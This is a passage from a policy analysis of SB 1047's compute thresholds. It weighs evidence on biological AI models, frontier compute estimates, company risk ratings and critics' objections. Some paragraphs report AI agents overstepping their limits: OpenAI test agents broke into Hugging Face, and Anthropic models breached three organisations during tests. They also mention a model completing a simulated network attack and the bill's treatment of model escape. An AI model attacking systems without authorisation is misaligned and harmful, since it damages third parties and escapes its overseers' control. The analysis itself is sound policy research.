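| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10^23 | 6 times | 1/170 |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 times | 1/93 |
| Evo 2, largest version | 2.25 × 10^24 | 22 times | 1/44 |

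The figure for the smaller Evo 2 comes from the same formula, with 6.5 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens.

None of these models came near the $100 million cost threshold either. At the earlier price of $1.39 per 10^18 operations, the largest Evo 2 would have cost about $3 million to train. Biology training runs can be less efficient than that price implies. The developers of xTrimoPGLM-100B used 768 A100 chips from 18 January to 30 June 2023, or about 3 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that is about $6 million, or $10 per 10^18 operations. At that rate, the largest Evo 2 would have cost about $22 million, still less than a quarter of the threshold.

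Biological models could eventually reach 10^26 operations. Epoch AI found that the training compute of the largest protein and DNA language models was growing about 3.7-fold a year, though it based that estimate on only 18 models. At that rate, starting from Evo 2's release in February 2025, the largest of these models would reach 10^26 around the start of 2028. Epoch AI's interval of 2.0 to 6.0 times a year gives a range from early 2027 to mid-2030. More specialised tools, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, use about a tenth as much compute, and their compute was growing only 2.2-fold a year.

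SB 1047 took its 10^26 figure from the federal order but left out the order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biology. The reason is unclear, and Newsom's message doesn't mention the omission. Cost is a plausible explanation, because the bill's supporters were presenting it as a law about very expensive models, and a run of 10^23 operations costs between $139,000 and $1 million at the prices above, which a university can afford. From June 2024, a biological threshold would also have needed an exemption from the $100 million condition to cover any model.

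The equal-performance clause in the spring drafts would not have filled this gap, because it relied on general-purpose benchmarks that can't be run on a DNA model.

### Evidence on the danger

The developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. Brixi and colleagues then tested the model on these viruses. It predicted their DNA poorly, and its scores for mutated proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements of how well the proteins functioned. When the researchers tried to make it produce such proteins, the results were essentially random.

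The largest model in the table, at 22 times the order's threshold, was nearly useless for designing human viruses, the developers' main worry. This was due to the choice of training data, so it can't be inferred from the model's compute. A much smaller model trained on different data could be more dangerous.

The developers ran these tests themselves, and the ones they describe concern human viruses rather than every biological hazard. They warn that further training on a specific task might undo the protection, and they can't prevent such training because anyone can download Evo 2.

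Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) reports that researchers later fine-tuned the model to design complete genomes for a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria. They tested 285 designs in the laboratory, and 16 worked. These viruses don't infect people, and doctors may one day use similar ones against infections that resist antibiotics. The genome was also very simple, with 11 genes. Still, the researchers designed these viruses with the smaller version of Evo 2, which was trained with about 1/1,100 of the compute in SB 1047's threshold. The other 269 designs failed, which shows that turning a model's output into something that works may take a lot of laboratory work.

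Earlier versions of Evo had already produced working biological parts, including gene-editing systems. Evo 1 used only an eighth of the compute set as the order's biological threshold. Evo 2 was better at designing bacteriophages, but the Arc Institute thinks its new architecture was probably the reason, so the comparison is weak evidence that more compute caused the improvement.

The best recent source on the field as a whole is Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 biology-related models released since September 2024. Researchers searched academic databases, used language models to sort about 34,000 papers and extracted details of each model. They checked by hand 72 notable models and every model that appeared to have safeguards. Only 2.5% of the models had a documented risk assessment, and 3.2% had any documented safeguards. Most of these precautions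 came from leading general-purpose language models, which the survey included. About 95% of those had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models.

These figures measure whether developers took precautions, not how dangerous their models are. Many of the models design ordinary drugs or predict the properties of harmless proteins, and may not need safeguards. The survey also relied on published papers, so it reveals little about private work at drug companies. It did not test whether the safeguards worked. Still, if one of these models is dangerous, its developer has probably not checked for that danger.

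Epoch AI also concluded that data constrained biological models more than compute did, and that compute might matter even less for misuse. Its earlier study found that protein language models benefited greatly from scale. EvolutionaryScale makes the same claim for ESM3, though it has a commercial reason to do so. Epoch's two findings could both be right, since more compute may improve a model's general performance on proteins without supplying the particular data that a dangerous use would require.

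In its spring 2026 review, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, described "steady, incremental progress" in biological AI tools. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) also noted that coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision, were making computational biology easier.

None of this work measures how much a specialised model increases someone's chance of making a biological weapon. Researchers have run trials of that kind with general chatbots, but a trial with novices would be a poor test of a DNA model because most novices could not use it. The evidence therefore supports Newsom's claim that small models as dangerous as the large ones SB 1047 targeted "may emerge", but it doesn't establish that any small biological model is that dangerous.

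### Would a lower threshold for biology have worked?

Heim and Koessler wrote that a compute threshold for a particular field makes sense only if compute strongly predicts risk there, and that it may be impractical if too many developers can reach it. They were unsure whether biology met these conditions. Research on scaling laws for biological models was scarce, and data quality seemed to matter much more for specialised tools than for general-purpose models. The specialised tools also needed only about a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would apply to many developers. Heim and Koessler were somewhat more open to a threshold for large language models trained on a lot of biological data, such as ESM3.

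The order's threshold of 10^23 would have been manageable in 2024 because it covered very few models, but it would have missed much of what biologists use. About one in five models in Epoch AI's survey is a fine-tuned version of an existing model, and the most common starting point is ESM-2, a family of protein models from Meta. Even the largest ESM-2 model is below 10^23. A threshold of 10^20 would cover RoseTTAFold and Evo 1, but it would also apply to academic projects costing a few thousand dollars, and universities produce most of the field's published models.

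The word "primarily" creates another gap, for models trained on biological data mixed with a larger amount of other data. Galactica, a scientific language model from Meta, used more than 10^23 operations and included biological databases in its training data, but most of that data was text, so Epoch AI concluded that the order's biological threshold probably didn't apply to it. Epoch AI also calculated that a general model could be trained with 10^25 operations on all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences and still fall outside both thresholds, as long as the sequences were a minority of the data. Such a model might be as good at biology as a smaller specialised model that the order covered.

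If a legislature removed the word "primarily", a general model with a few protein sequences in its data might be covered at 10^23. A rule based on the type of biological data would more closely match the danger that the Evo 2 tests identified. However, scientists would have to keep a list of sensitive data up to date, and the developers of vaccines and disease-surveillance tools would often need the same data.

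### Newsom's objection and the supporters' reply

If Newsom was right about small specialised models, the legislature could have added a lower threshold for biology or required capability tests for models of any size. Either change would have extended the bill to developers it did not cover. Newsom proposed neither in his veto message, and his sentence about small models ends with a worry about curtailing innovation. Covering university laboratories and small biotechnology companies would have made that worry more serious.

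Supporters of the bill thought this showed the objection was insincere. Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, argued that Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a wider bill. He noted that Newsom had earlier complained about a "chilling effect" on small developers, and then rejected the bill because it didn't apply to them. Mowshowitz also quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who said there were good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, such as keeping it easy for startups to enter the market, and the commentator Michael Cohen, who pointed out that Newsom could have asked Wiener for a stronger bill, or accepted rules for large models first and extended them later.

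This is persuasive about Newsom's motives, but it doesn't show that his claim was wrong. A law can cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones at the same time. Someone who thinks a law does both might reasonably want to change its target rather than just widen it. Capability tests could exempt a harmless model trained with 10^26 operations and cover a dangerous biological model trained with 10^23, so they wouldn't necessarily increase the number of regulated developers.

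That is the best answer to the supporters, but such a law would be hard to apply to biology. The state would have to choose which of more than a thousand models to test, and neither compute nor cost would help it much. It would need another initial filter, perhaps based on training data or on what a model was built to do, and Newsom didn't suggest one in his message.

The bill's failure to cover small biological models is also a poor reason to leave large models unregulated. Newsom warned of a "false sense of security", meaning that a law about large models might make people less careful about small ones. That could happen, but biological models had few safeguards to weaken. Even without SB 1047, which California never enacted, Epoch AI found documented safeguards in only 1.4% of the biological models that weren't leading language models.

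SB 1047 might also have reduced some of the risk from small models indirectly. Using a tool like Evo 2 takes skill, and a coding agent built on a large general model can supply some of that skill. The bill required developers of covered models to consider what their models could do in combination with other software, which could have included biological tools. This would have helped only where the user depended on a covered model, and a trained biologist could run Evo 2 without one.

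Heim and Koessler expected other laws to deal with part of the danger from models that use little compute. One such law could require companies that make DNA to order to check whether a customer has requested a dangerous sequence. The check wouldn't depend on how much compute, if any, went into designing the sequence. NTI reported in 2026 that members of both US parties had backed the first serious bill to make such screening mandatory.

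## The most capable models of 2025 and 2026 against the 10^26 line

SB 1047's supporters expected dangerous capabilities to appear first in the largest general-purpose models. By autumn 2026, developers and government testers had published risk findings about models on both sides of 10^26 operations, which gave some evidence to test this. The most serious findings concerned models that were probably above the threshold, but their developers had not said how much compute they used.

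### How much compute the models used

When developers don't report training compute, outsiders have to estimate it, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains. Without details of the chips or the training data, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve to models whose compute it knows and finds the amount of compute that matches the new model's score. It then takes the median across benchmarks. When tested on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

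Such an error matters for a model near the threshold, but not for one trained with 10^24 operations. Epoch AI's lowest figure for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 operations. If that were too low by a factor of 2.2, the actual figure would be 1.4 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is an easier case. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train it, at a cost of about $490 million. The estimate relies on what xAI disclosed about Grok 3 and on vague statements about how much more compute it used for Grok 4. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, those chip-hours give about 3.5 × 10^26 operations, while Epoch AI puts the total at about 5 × 10^26. With either total, Grok 4 would have comfortably met both SB 1047's compute test and its cost test.

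In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, but other companies had probably done larger ones by then. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have reached about 3.3 × 10^27 operations by the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, fourteen months after Grok 4.

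OpenAI has given no total for Astra, but its president, Greg Brockman, said it was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 chips. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* describes them in one place as 100,000 server racks. As each of those racks holds 72 chips, that would mean 7.2 million chips, so Brockman's version is much more plausible. Even if the chips were no faster than H100s, they would perform:

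100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day

At H100 speeds, Astra's chips would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days. The actual chips were Blackwells, which are newer and faster, and an outside estimate puts Astra's pre-training at about six months. Six months at H100 speeds would give 6 × 10^26 operations and cost about $860 million at $2 per chip-hour. Astra was almost certainly above both thresholds, although nobody outside OpenAI knows by how much.

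It is harder to tell whether Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, crossed the threshold. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on the model's unusually large jump in capability, reports finding no reliable compute estimates for recent models. Leaked information suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of models, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. Epoch AI's guess for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, is 1.5 × 10^26 operations, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. A model from a larger class, trained a year later, was therefore probably above the threshold.

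Anthropic has made one direct statement about 10^26. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, reported that the company contacted him to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 model and that future models would be much bigger.

These figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research, and SB 1047 would probably not have counted most of it.

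### Ten models and the most serious findings about them

Companies grade danger on different scales. Anthropic uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Its February 2026 risk report describes ASL-2 as baseline safeguards and ASL-3 as much stronger ones, for models that could meaningfully help with the threats Anthropic worries about most if anyone could use them freely. OpenAI rates models by type of harm, with "high" and "critical" as the top two ratings. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" and lower alert thresholds that show when a model is getting close to a critical level.

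The table compares these findings with the compute estimates. The two figures for GPT-4.5 are the ends of the range of estimates discussed earlier.

| Model | Training operations | Position against 10^26 | Most serious finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 3.3 × 10^24, plus reinforcement learning | Below | No comparable rating |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 6.4 × 10^25 to 5.7 × 10^26 | Probably above | "Medium" risk |
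| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | No figure, probably over 10^25 | Unknown | Cyber alert threshold, but no critical level |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 5 × 10^25, speculative | Probably below | ASL-2 |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 1.5 × 10^26, speculative | Probably above | ASL-3, as a precaution |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | About 5 × 10^26 | Above | No comparable rating |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | No figure, very likely less than GPT-4.5 | Unknown | "High" in biology, as a precaution |
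| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) | No figure | Unknown | ASL-3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | No figure | Probably above | Withheld from general release; completed a simulated network attack |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | No figure, over 100,000 chips | Almost certainly above | "Critical" in cybersecurity |

The worst findings are at the bottom of the table, where the models were probably largest. The threshold's defenders would predict this, but ten models are too few to establish much, and half have no compute figure. The later models also had better training methods and were given harder tests, so the table can't show how much of the difference is due to compute.

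Companies also put the most effort into testing their strongest models, which tend to be their largest. An equally dangerous smaller model would be less likely to have a published finding, so "No comparable rating" doesn't mean that DeepSeek-R1 or Grok 4 was safe.

The missing figures would have been less of a problem for the law itself, because a company knows its own compute even if it won't tell the public.

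### Comparisons within one company

Models that a company releases together make a fairer comparison, because they probably share many training methods and the company tests them in similar ways. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 together. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had the capabilities that call for ASL-3 protections, so it applied them as a precaution and left Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. Epoch AI estimates that Opus 4 was trained with just over 10^26 operations and Sonnet 4 with 5 × 10^25.

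If those estimates are right, California's 10^26 threshold separated Opus 4 from Sonnet 4, as their developer did. This is probably partly luck, since Epoch AI calls both figures speculative and the low end of its range for Opus 4 equals its estimate for Sonnet 4. Still, the larger model was the more worrying one, and a compute threshold works only if that is usually true.

SB 1047's cost threshold could have excluded Opus 4 if Anthropic had trained it later. The computing power a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. If cloud prices had fallen at the same rate from $1.39 per 10^18 operations in 2024, they would have reached about $0.63 in 2026. A new model like Opus 4, trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, would then have cost $94 million, which is below the bill's threshold of $100 million plus a small adjustment for inflation.

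The gap between the two sizes of model didn't last. Anthropic's February 2026 report lists Opus 4.6 as its best model and Sonnet 4.6 as less capable "but still strong enough that we require ASL-3 protections". Only Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the three main models in the report, did not require them. Larger models still posed more risk than smaller ones available at the same time, as a compute threshold assumes, but the level of risk that required ASL-3 protections spread from Opus to Sonnet in about nine months. Anthropic hasn't said how much compute Sonnet 4.6 used. If it used about as much as Sonnet 4, it was below the threshold even though Anthropic considered its capabilities serious enough to require stronger safeguards.

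OpenAI's models show the same problem more clearly. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 as medium risk in February 2025. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a web browser and other software, as "high" in biology, and in August it did the same with GPT-5. As Epoch AI argues, GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. The labels aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI revised its rating scheme between the February and July ratings and both "high" ratings were precautions. But a law that ranked GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 by compute would have put GPT-4.5 first, although it was the less worrying model.

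In November 2026, OpenAI published data that help to explain this. It released the log-perplexity of its base models, which is essentially the loss that pre-training reduces. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, on thezvi, that the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 was far more capable. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

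Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and had improved very substantially by GPT-6.2. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said its models began producing groundbreaking mathematics once log-perplexity fell to about 0.76. Mowshowitz accepted that account but wasn't sure the lower score was the cause, since many things were improving at once. The scores also come from a small amount of test data, and a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have affected them.

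These figures suggest that pre-training compute tracked OpenAI's progress poorly between 2023 and 2025 and may have tracked it better in 2026. They don't show how much compute each model used, because better training methods also lower loss.

### Cyberattacks

The strongest evidence of danger concerns cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed all of them in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but even the lower figure is worrying because an attacker can try again. The result doesn't establish how often the model would succeed against a real company with staff watching its network.

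Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos Preview, which reports the model's capabilities and safety tests, that it had decided not to make the model generally available because of its "large increase in capabilities". It instead gave the model to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. A company loses money by holding back its best model, so the decision is better evidence of concern than a rating would be, although it may also have helped Anthropic's reputation for caution.

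In September 2026, OpenAI judged under its own framework that Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level in cybersecurity. SB 1047 would probably or almost certainly have covered both Astra and the model in Anthropic's decision.

The finding for Gemini 2.5 Pro was milder. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, reported that the model had not reached any of Google DeepMind's critical levels for cyberattacks, weapons or automated research. It had crossed an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up its safeguards. A compute threshold used as an initial filter is meant to prompt that kind of attention, but no public figure shows whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

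Models under test also got into real organisations' systems in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during tests that its staff had set up wrongly. Code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

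None of these outcomes came close to a critical harm as SB 1047 defined it, but they are more informative than a benchmark score because the targets were real and nobody had authorised the attacks. Reliable compute figures for the models are again missing, although the largest companies' newest models were the most likely to exceed 10^26.

The incidents support one part of the case for a compute threshold. They happened while companies were still finding out what their models could do, so a law triggered only by dangerous test results would not yet have applied.

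### Biological weapons

The findings on biology are less clear. In 2025 the companies based their ratings of Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 on what they could not rule out rather than on demonstrated capabilities. A year later Anthropic was more definite, warning in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping people create new kinds of chemical or biological weapons.

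The best-designed experiment gave less cause for alarm, but it tested older models and a different kind of user. Hong and co-authors ran a randomised trial with 153 novices attempting biology laboratory work. One group could use mid-2025 language models and the internet, while the other had only the internet. The groups did not differ significantly on the main outcome.

That comparison suits SB 1047 well because the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so the relevant measure is how much a model adds to a web search. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that one group was better at biology from the start. Ratings by a company's own experts can't rule out that kind of error.

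The trial doesn't rule out real danger. In a group of this size, a moderate effect can fail to reach statistical significance, and even a small increase in the number of capable attackers would matter if one of them caused mass casualties. The trial also didn't cover the models of 2026 or the well-resourced groups in Anthropic's warning, which may have trained scientists and need help only with the hardest steps.

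If the novices' results are typical, the biological risk of the leading models of mid-2025 was lower than the precautionary ratings suggested. Biological risk alone might then not have justified covering some of the first models above 10^26. The cyber findings of 2026 are a better argument for the threshold than the biology findings of 2025.

### Large models without a serious finding

GPT-4.5 is the clearest candidate for a model that SB 1047 would have covered needlessly. Its training compute was probably above 10^26 operations, its developer rated it as medium risk, and smaller models soon did better at many tasks. Grok 3 may be another. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 operations, about nine times its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4, but Grok 3 has no risk rating comparable to those of Anthropic's models. The case for calling Grok 3 harmless is weaker than for GPT-4.5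 because it depends mostly on a lack of evidence.

Hardly anyone had tested models of that size when both models came out in February 2025, so it would be unfair to count either as a plain mistake by an initial filter. The duties that would have continued after reassuring test results are harder to justify.

A large amount of training compute doesn't guarantee a leading model either. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was still in training when Epoch AI estimated its compute at 5.2 × 10^25 operations, more than twice its estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI judged that Behemoth did not clearly outperform the best models from competing companies. SB 1047 would not have covered Behemoth, whose compute was about half the bill's threshold.

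Video models could become a larger source of needless coverage. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3 probably each took more than 10^25 operations to train. It infers this from their quality and their developers' resources, since video models have no standard benchmarks. Video generators are unlikely to cause a critical harm, but the bill did not exempt them. One that passed both thresholds would have had the same initial duties as Astra.

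### How many models pass 10^26

By mid-2025, before Grok 4 was released, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it believed were trained with at least 10^25 operations. It gave figures for 25 of them and put only two above 10^26, Grok 3 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4. It gave no figure for the other eight, which included GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so more than two models may have exceeded 10^26.

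Even these small counts depend on uncertain estimates. In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* counted two public models above 10^26, citing Epoch AI. Opus 4 wasn't out yet, and Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has only one model from before May with a figure above 10^26, so Epoch AI had probably lowered its estimate for the second model in the meantime.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, a commentary on SB 53, claims that no current model meets the 10^26 threshold and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above existing training runs. The second claim can't be right, because Epoch AI estimates that training the original GPT-4 of 2023 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold, and that training Grok 3 took more than four times the threshold.

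Two forecasts from spring 2025 predict rapid growth in the number of models above 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, assumes that the total computing power available for AI will grow about 4.1-fold a year. It assigns 40% of that compute to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. It then divides the training compute among large and small models in the same pattern as in 2017 to 2023, varying the largest model's share between 5% and 50%. Its median forecast is 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148.

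Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds* (2025) started from investment in the largest training run. Epoch AI projected how much compute that money would buy, how many models would come close to the largest one, and how many notable models developers would release each year. Its median forecast was 10 models above 10^26 by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, and 235 by 2030.

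If the number grows at a steady rate between the last two dates, it would reach about 120 models at the end of 2028. That is 50% more than Kumar and Manning's median but within their interval. The two forecasts aren't independent, since both use Epoch AI's database of notable models.

Epoch AI also tried less likely assumptions. It projected that 61 models would pass 10^26 by 2030 if investment levelled off after the data centres then under construction were built, and 528 if investment boomed across many companies. Its range for the start of 2027 was already 10 to 80 models.

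The forecasts are not direct counts of the models SB 1047 would cover. Epoch AI counts each new training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1 built on it count as one model. If xAI made Grok 4 by training Grok 3 further, those two would also count as one. Kumar and Manning point out that some models will be available only in other countries, where a California law would not reach them. But the database leaves out models that are secret or not notable enough. Neither forecast applies SB 1047's cost threshold, which would exclude some of the models just above 10^26.

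We can't yet tell reliably which forecast is doing better. In the figures described here, only three models have an Epoch AI estimate above 10^26, while Epoch expected 10 by the start of 2026. Companies may have trained fewer very large models than Epoch expected because they were improving smaller ones through reinforcement learning. Or they may just have stopped publishing enough detail for anyone to estimate their compute. Astra is almost certainly above the threshold but isn't among the three.

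## Newsom's objection: risk depends on where a system is used

Newsom also objected that SB 1047 ignored how people use AI systems. He wrote in his veto message that the bill did not consider whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions, or uses sensitive data. He said it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

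Engineers usually assess a system's safety in the setting where it will be used, as Newsom wanted. They judge a self-driving car, for example, on particular roads, at particular speeds and in particular weather. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this downstream safety. Upstream safety concerns a general-purpose model before anyone has chosen a use for it, including whether the model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. SB 1047 regulated upstream safety, while Newsom wanted a law based on downstream safety.

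### A shop's chatbot and a hospital's small model

Newsom gave no examples, but two Wall Street Journal journalists, whom Mowshowitz quoted on thezvi, wrote that small models sometimes help with electrical grids and medical records, while large ones may only handle customer service. The bill's final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), is fairly clear about both kinds of case.

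Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which costs $278 million at the price assumed earlier. An online shop pays for access and uses the model to answer questions about deliveries and refunds. Under SB 1047, the company would have had all of a developer's duties, including the safety protocol, the tests before release and the yearly audit, while the shop would have had none, because the bill defined a developer as whoever did the initial training or a very large amount of fine-tuning.

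The company would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm. The bill did not cover a leaked home address or a wrong answer about a refund. A critic would say the bill had no need to cover a model used to answer a shop's customers, since that is one of the least harmful uses of AI.

But the company's duties do not depend on the shop. They begin before training and would be the same whether the company had a thousand customers or none. Mowshowitz correctly replied to Newsom that the bill restricted only the release of unsafe models, not functions. He exaggerated when he claimed that a developer was "in the clear" once it could release its model, because the audits, annual reviews and incident reports would have continued.

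Newsom's objection fits better if a company trains a model of this size only for customer service and never offers it for anything else. Spending $278 million on such a model would be unusual, but the bill did not exempt it. The narrow purpose would have reduced the burden somewhat, because the company could take its safeguards into account when testing and its security only had to suit the model's risks. The company would still have had to publish a protocol and hire an auditor.

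Suppose a hospital uses a small model to decide which emergency patients to treat first. Training the model took 10^22 operations and cost about $14,000. Neither the developer nor the hospital would have had any duties under SB 1047. If the model ranked a patient too low and the patient died, that death would not be a critical harm under the bill, nor would several such deaths, even though critics could say the bill missed a dangerous system.

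A small model that controls an electrical grid is a harder case. Assume that a mistake cuts off 25,000 megawatts, roughly California's average demand, for two hours, and that each megawatt-hour of lost supply costs customers $10,000:

25,000 megawatts × 2 hours × $10,000 per megawatt-hour = $500 million

That reaches the bill's $500 million figure, but the bill also required a kind of criminal conduct, which an honest forecasting error would not be. A bad enough blackout might still have counted under the bill's category for other grave harms of comparable severity. If so, the small model could cause what would otherwise be a critical harm, and neither its developer nor the utility would have had any duties under SB 1047.

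### Is safety a property of a model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology) that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link. The email may look like an ordinary message about an urgent work deadline. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the criminal does not have to show the model. A developer could reliably prevent its model from writing such emails only by making it refuse to write any emails.

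Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. They think that the difficult steps are obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the weapon, and that most questions about these steps would be about ordinary biology. A model that could never help an attacker would have to refuse all questions about bioengineering. They conclude that most defences belong at the places where attackers use a model's output, such as email filters. They also think that policymakers had no meaningful basis for choosing a compute threshold and settled on 10^26 "rather arbitrarily".

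This is a good argument against requiring a developer to guarantee that nobody can misuse its model. SB 1047 required only that developers take reasonable care and not release a model if the risk was unreasonable. The argument is weaker against using compute to choose which models to test. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testers to find out what the leading models enable attackers to do, so that others have time to prepare. Their example is a system that can automate a complex cyberattack from start to finish. A state that wants this kind of warning needs some way to choose which models to test first, and it is reasonable to start with the largest.

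They would prefer outsiders to do the testing, because a developer has little reason to look for misuse that it cannot prevent. This is a fair criticism of SB 1047, which mostly left the testing to developers and had outside auditors check their compliance.

The phishing argument also assumes that a person hides part of the plan from the model. An AI agent that breaks into a network by itself needs much more information about the attack, so its developer has a better chance of training it to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their essay is mainly about misuse by people and that the argument applies less strongly to accidents.

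Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher, replied to them in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He credited them with several important points but argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or the place where people use it. That seems right, because an email filter can protect people from phishing written by any model but cannot stop a thief from copying a developer's model.

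### Ng's electric motor and Li's objections

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, made a simpler version of the context argument in *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California's Proposed AI Law is Bad*. He argued that because an electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, lawmakers should regulate those products rather than the motor. He repeated the comparison in TIME, where he wrote that the bill's dollar thresholds had made it "less bad" by exempting some developers. He did not discuss whether models above those thresholds were more dangerous than those below.

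The comparison with motors is weak for critical harms because a more capable model, unlike a bigger motor, might give an attacker expertise they lack, such as how to build a bomb. Governments also sometimes regulate both an ingredient and the finished product. The European Union, for example, restricts sales of ammonium nitrate to the public because people can make explosives from it, even though most of it becomes fertiliser.

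Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, criticized the thresholds more directly in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024). She called them arbitrary and complained that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes. She wrote that it covered models that used a certain amount of compute or cost $100 million, but a new model had to meet both conditions. She also warned that universities would fall under the bill if they received much more computing power. They might, but a university's model would be just as capable of enabling a critical harm as a company's model of the same quality.

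Li's best point was that a developer cannot predict every use of its model, which is a reason not to blame developers for everything their customers do. It also makes it hard for a law to classify general-purpose models by use, because nobody knows the uses when training begins. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in an open letter to Li that she had offered too little of an alternative.

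### Risks that do not depend on the customer

In August 2024, Wiener answered similar criticism from Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress. In Safe Secure AI's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), he said the bill was about dangers such as new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banking system. In his example of an attack on the grid, the attacker's model could run on a rented computer anywhere, so a law that checks only the AI systems inside power companies would not cover it.

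A customer's business is therefore a poor guide to the risk of a critical harm, because the same general-purpose model can serve a shop, a hospital and a criminal who has signed up under a false name. Mowshowitz made this argument in his reply to Newsom, and added that a developer can no longer control how a model is used once it publishes the parameters. A state can forbid harmful uses of an open-weight model, but a ban is unlikely to deter people who plan mass murder.

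Some risks arise before any customer has access to a model, such as theft during training and internal use, which can go on for months before the company sells the model. SB 1047 covered internal use by requiring developers to assess a model before using it for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance. It also counted a model's theft, escape or unrequested autonomous behaviour as a safety incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

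Testing carries risk too, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, and a law that applied only to deployed systems might not have covered that incident. SB 1047 would have helped only in part, because it did not require the assessment before testing. However, the duties that began before training would already have applied if the models were above the thresholds.

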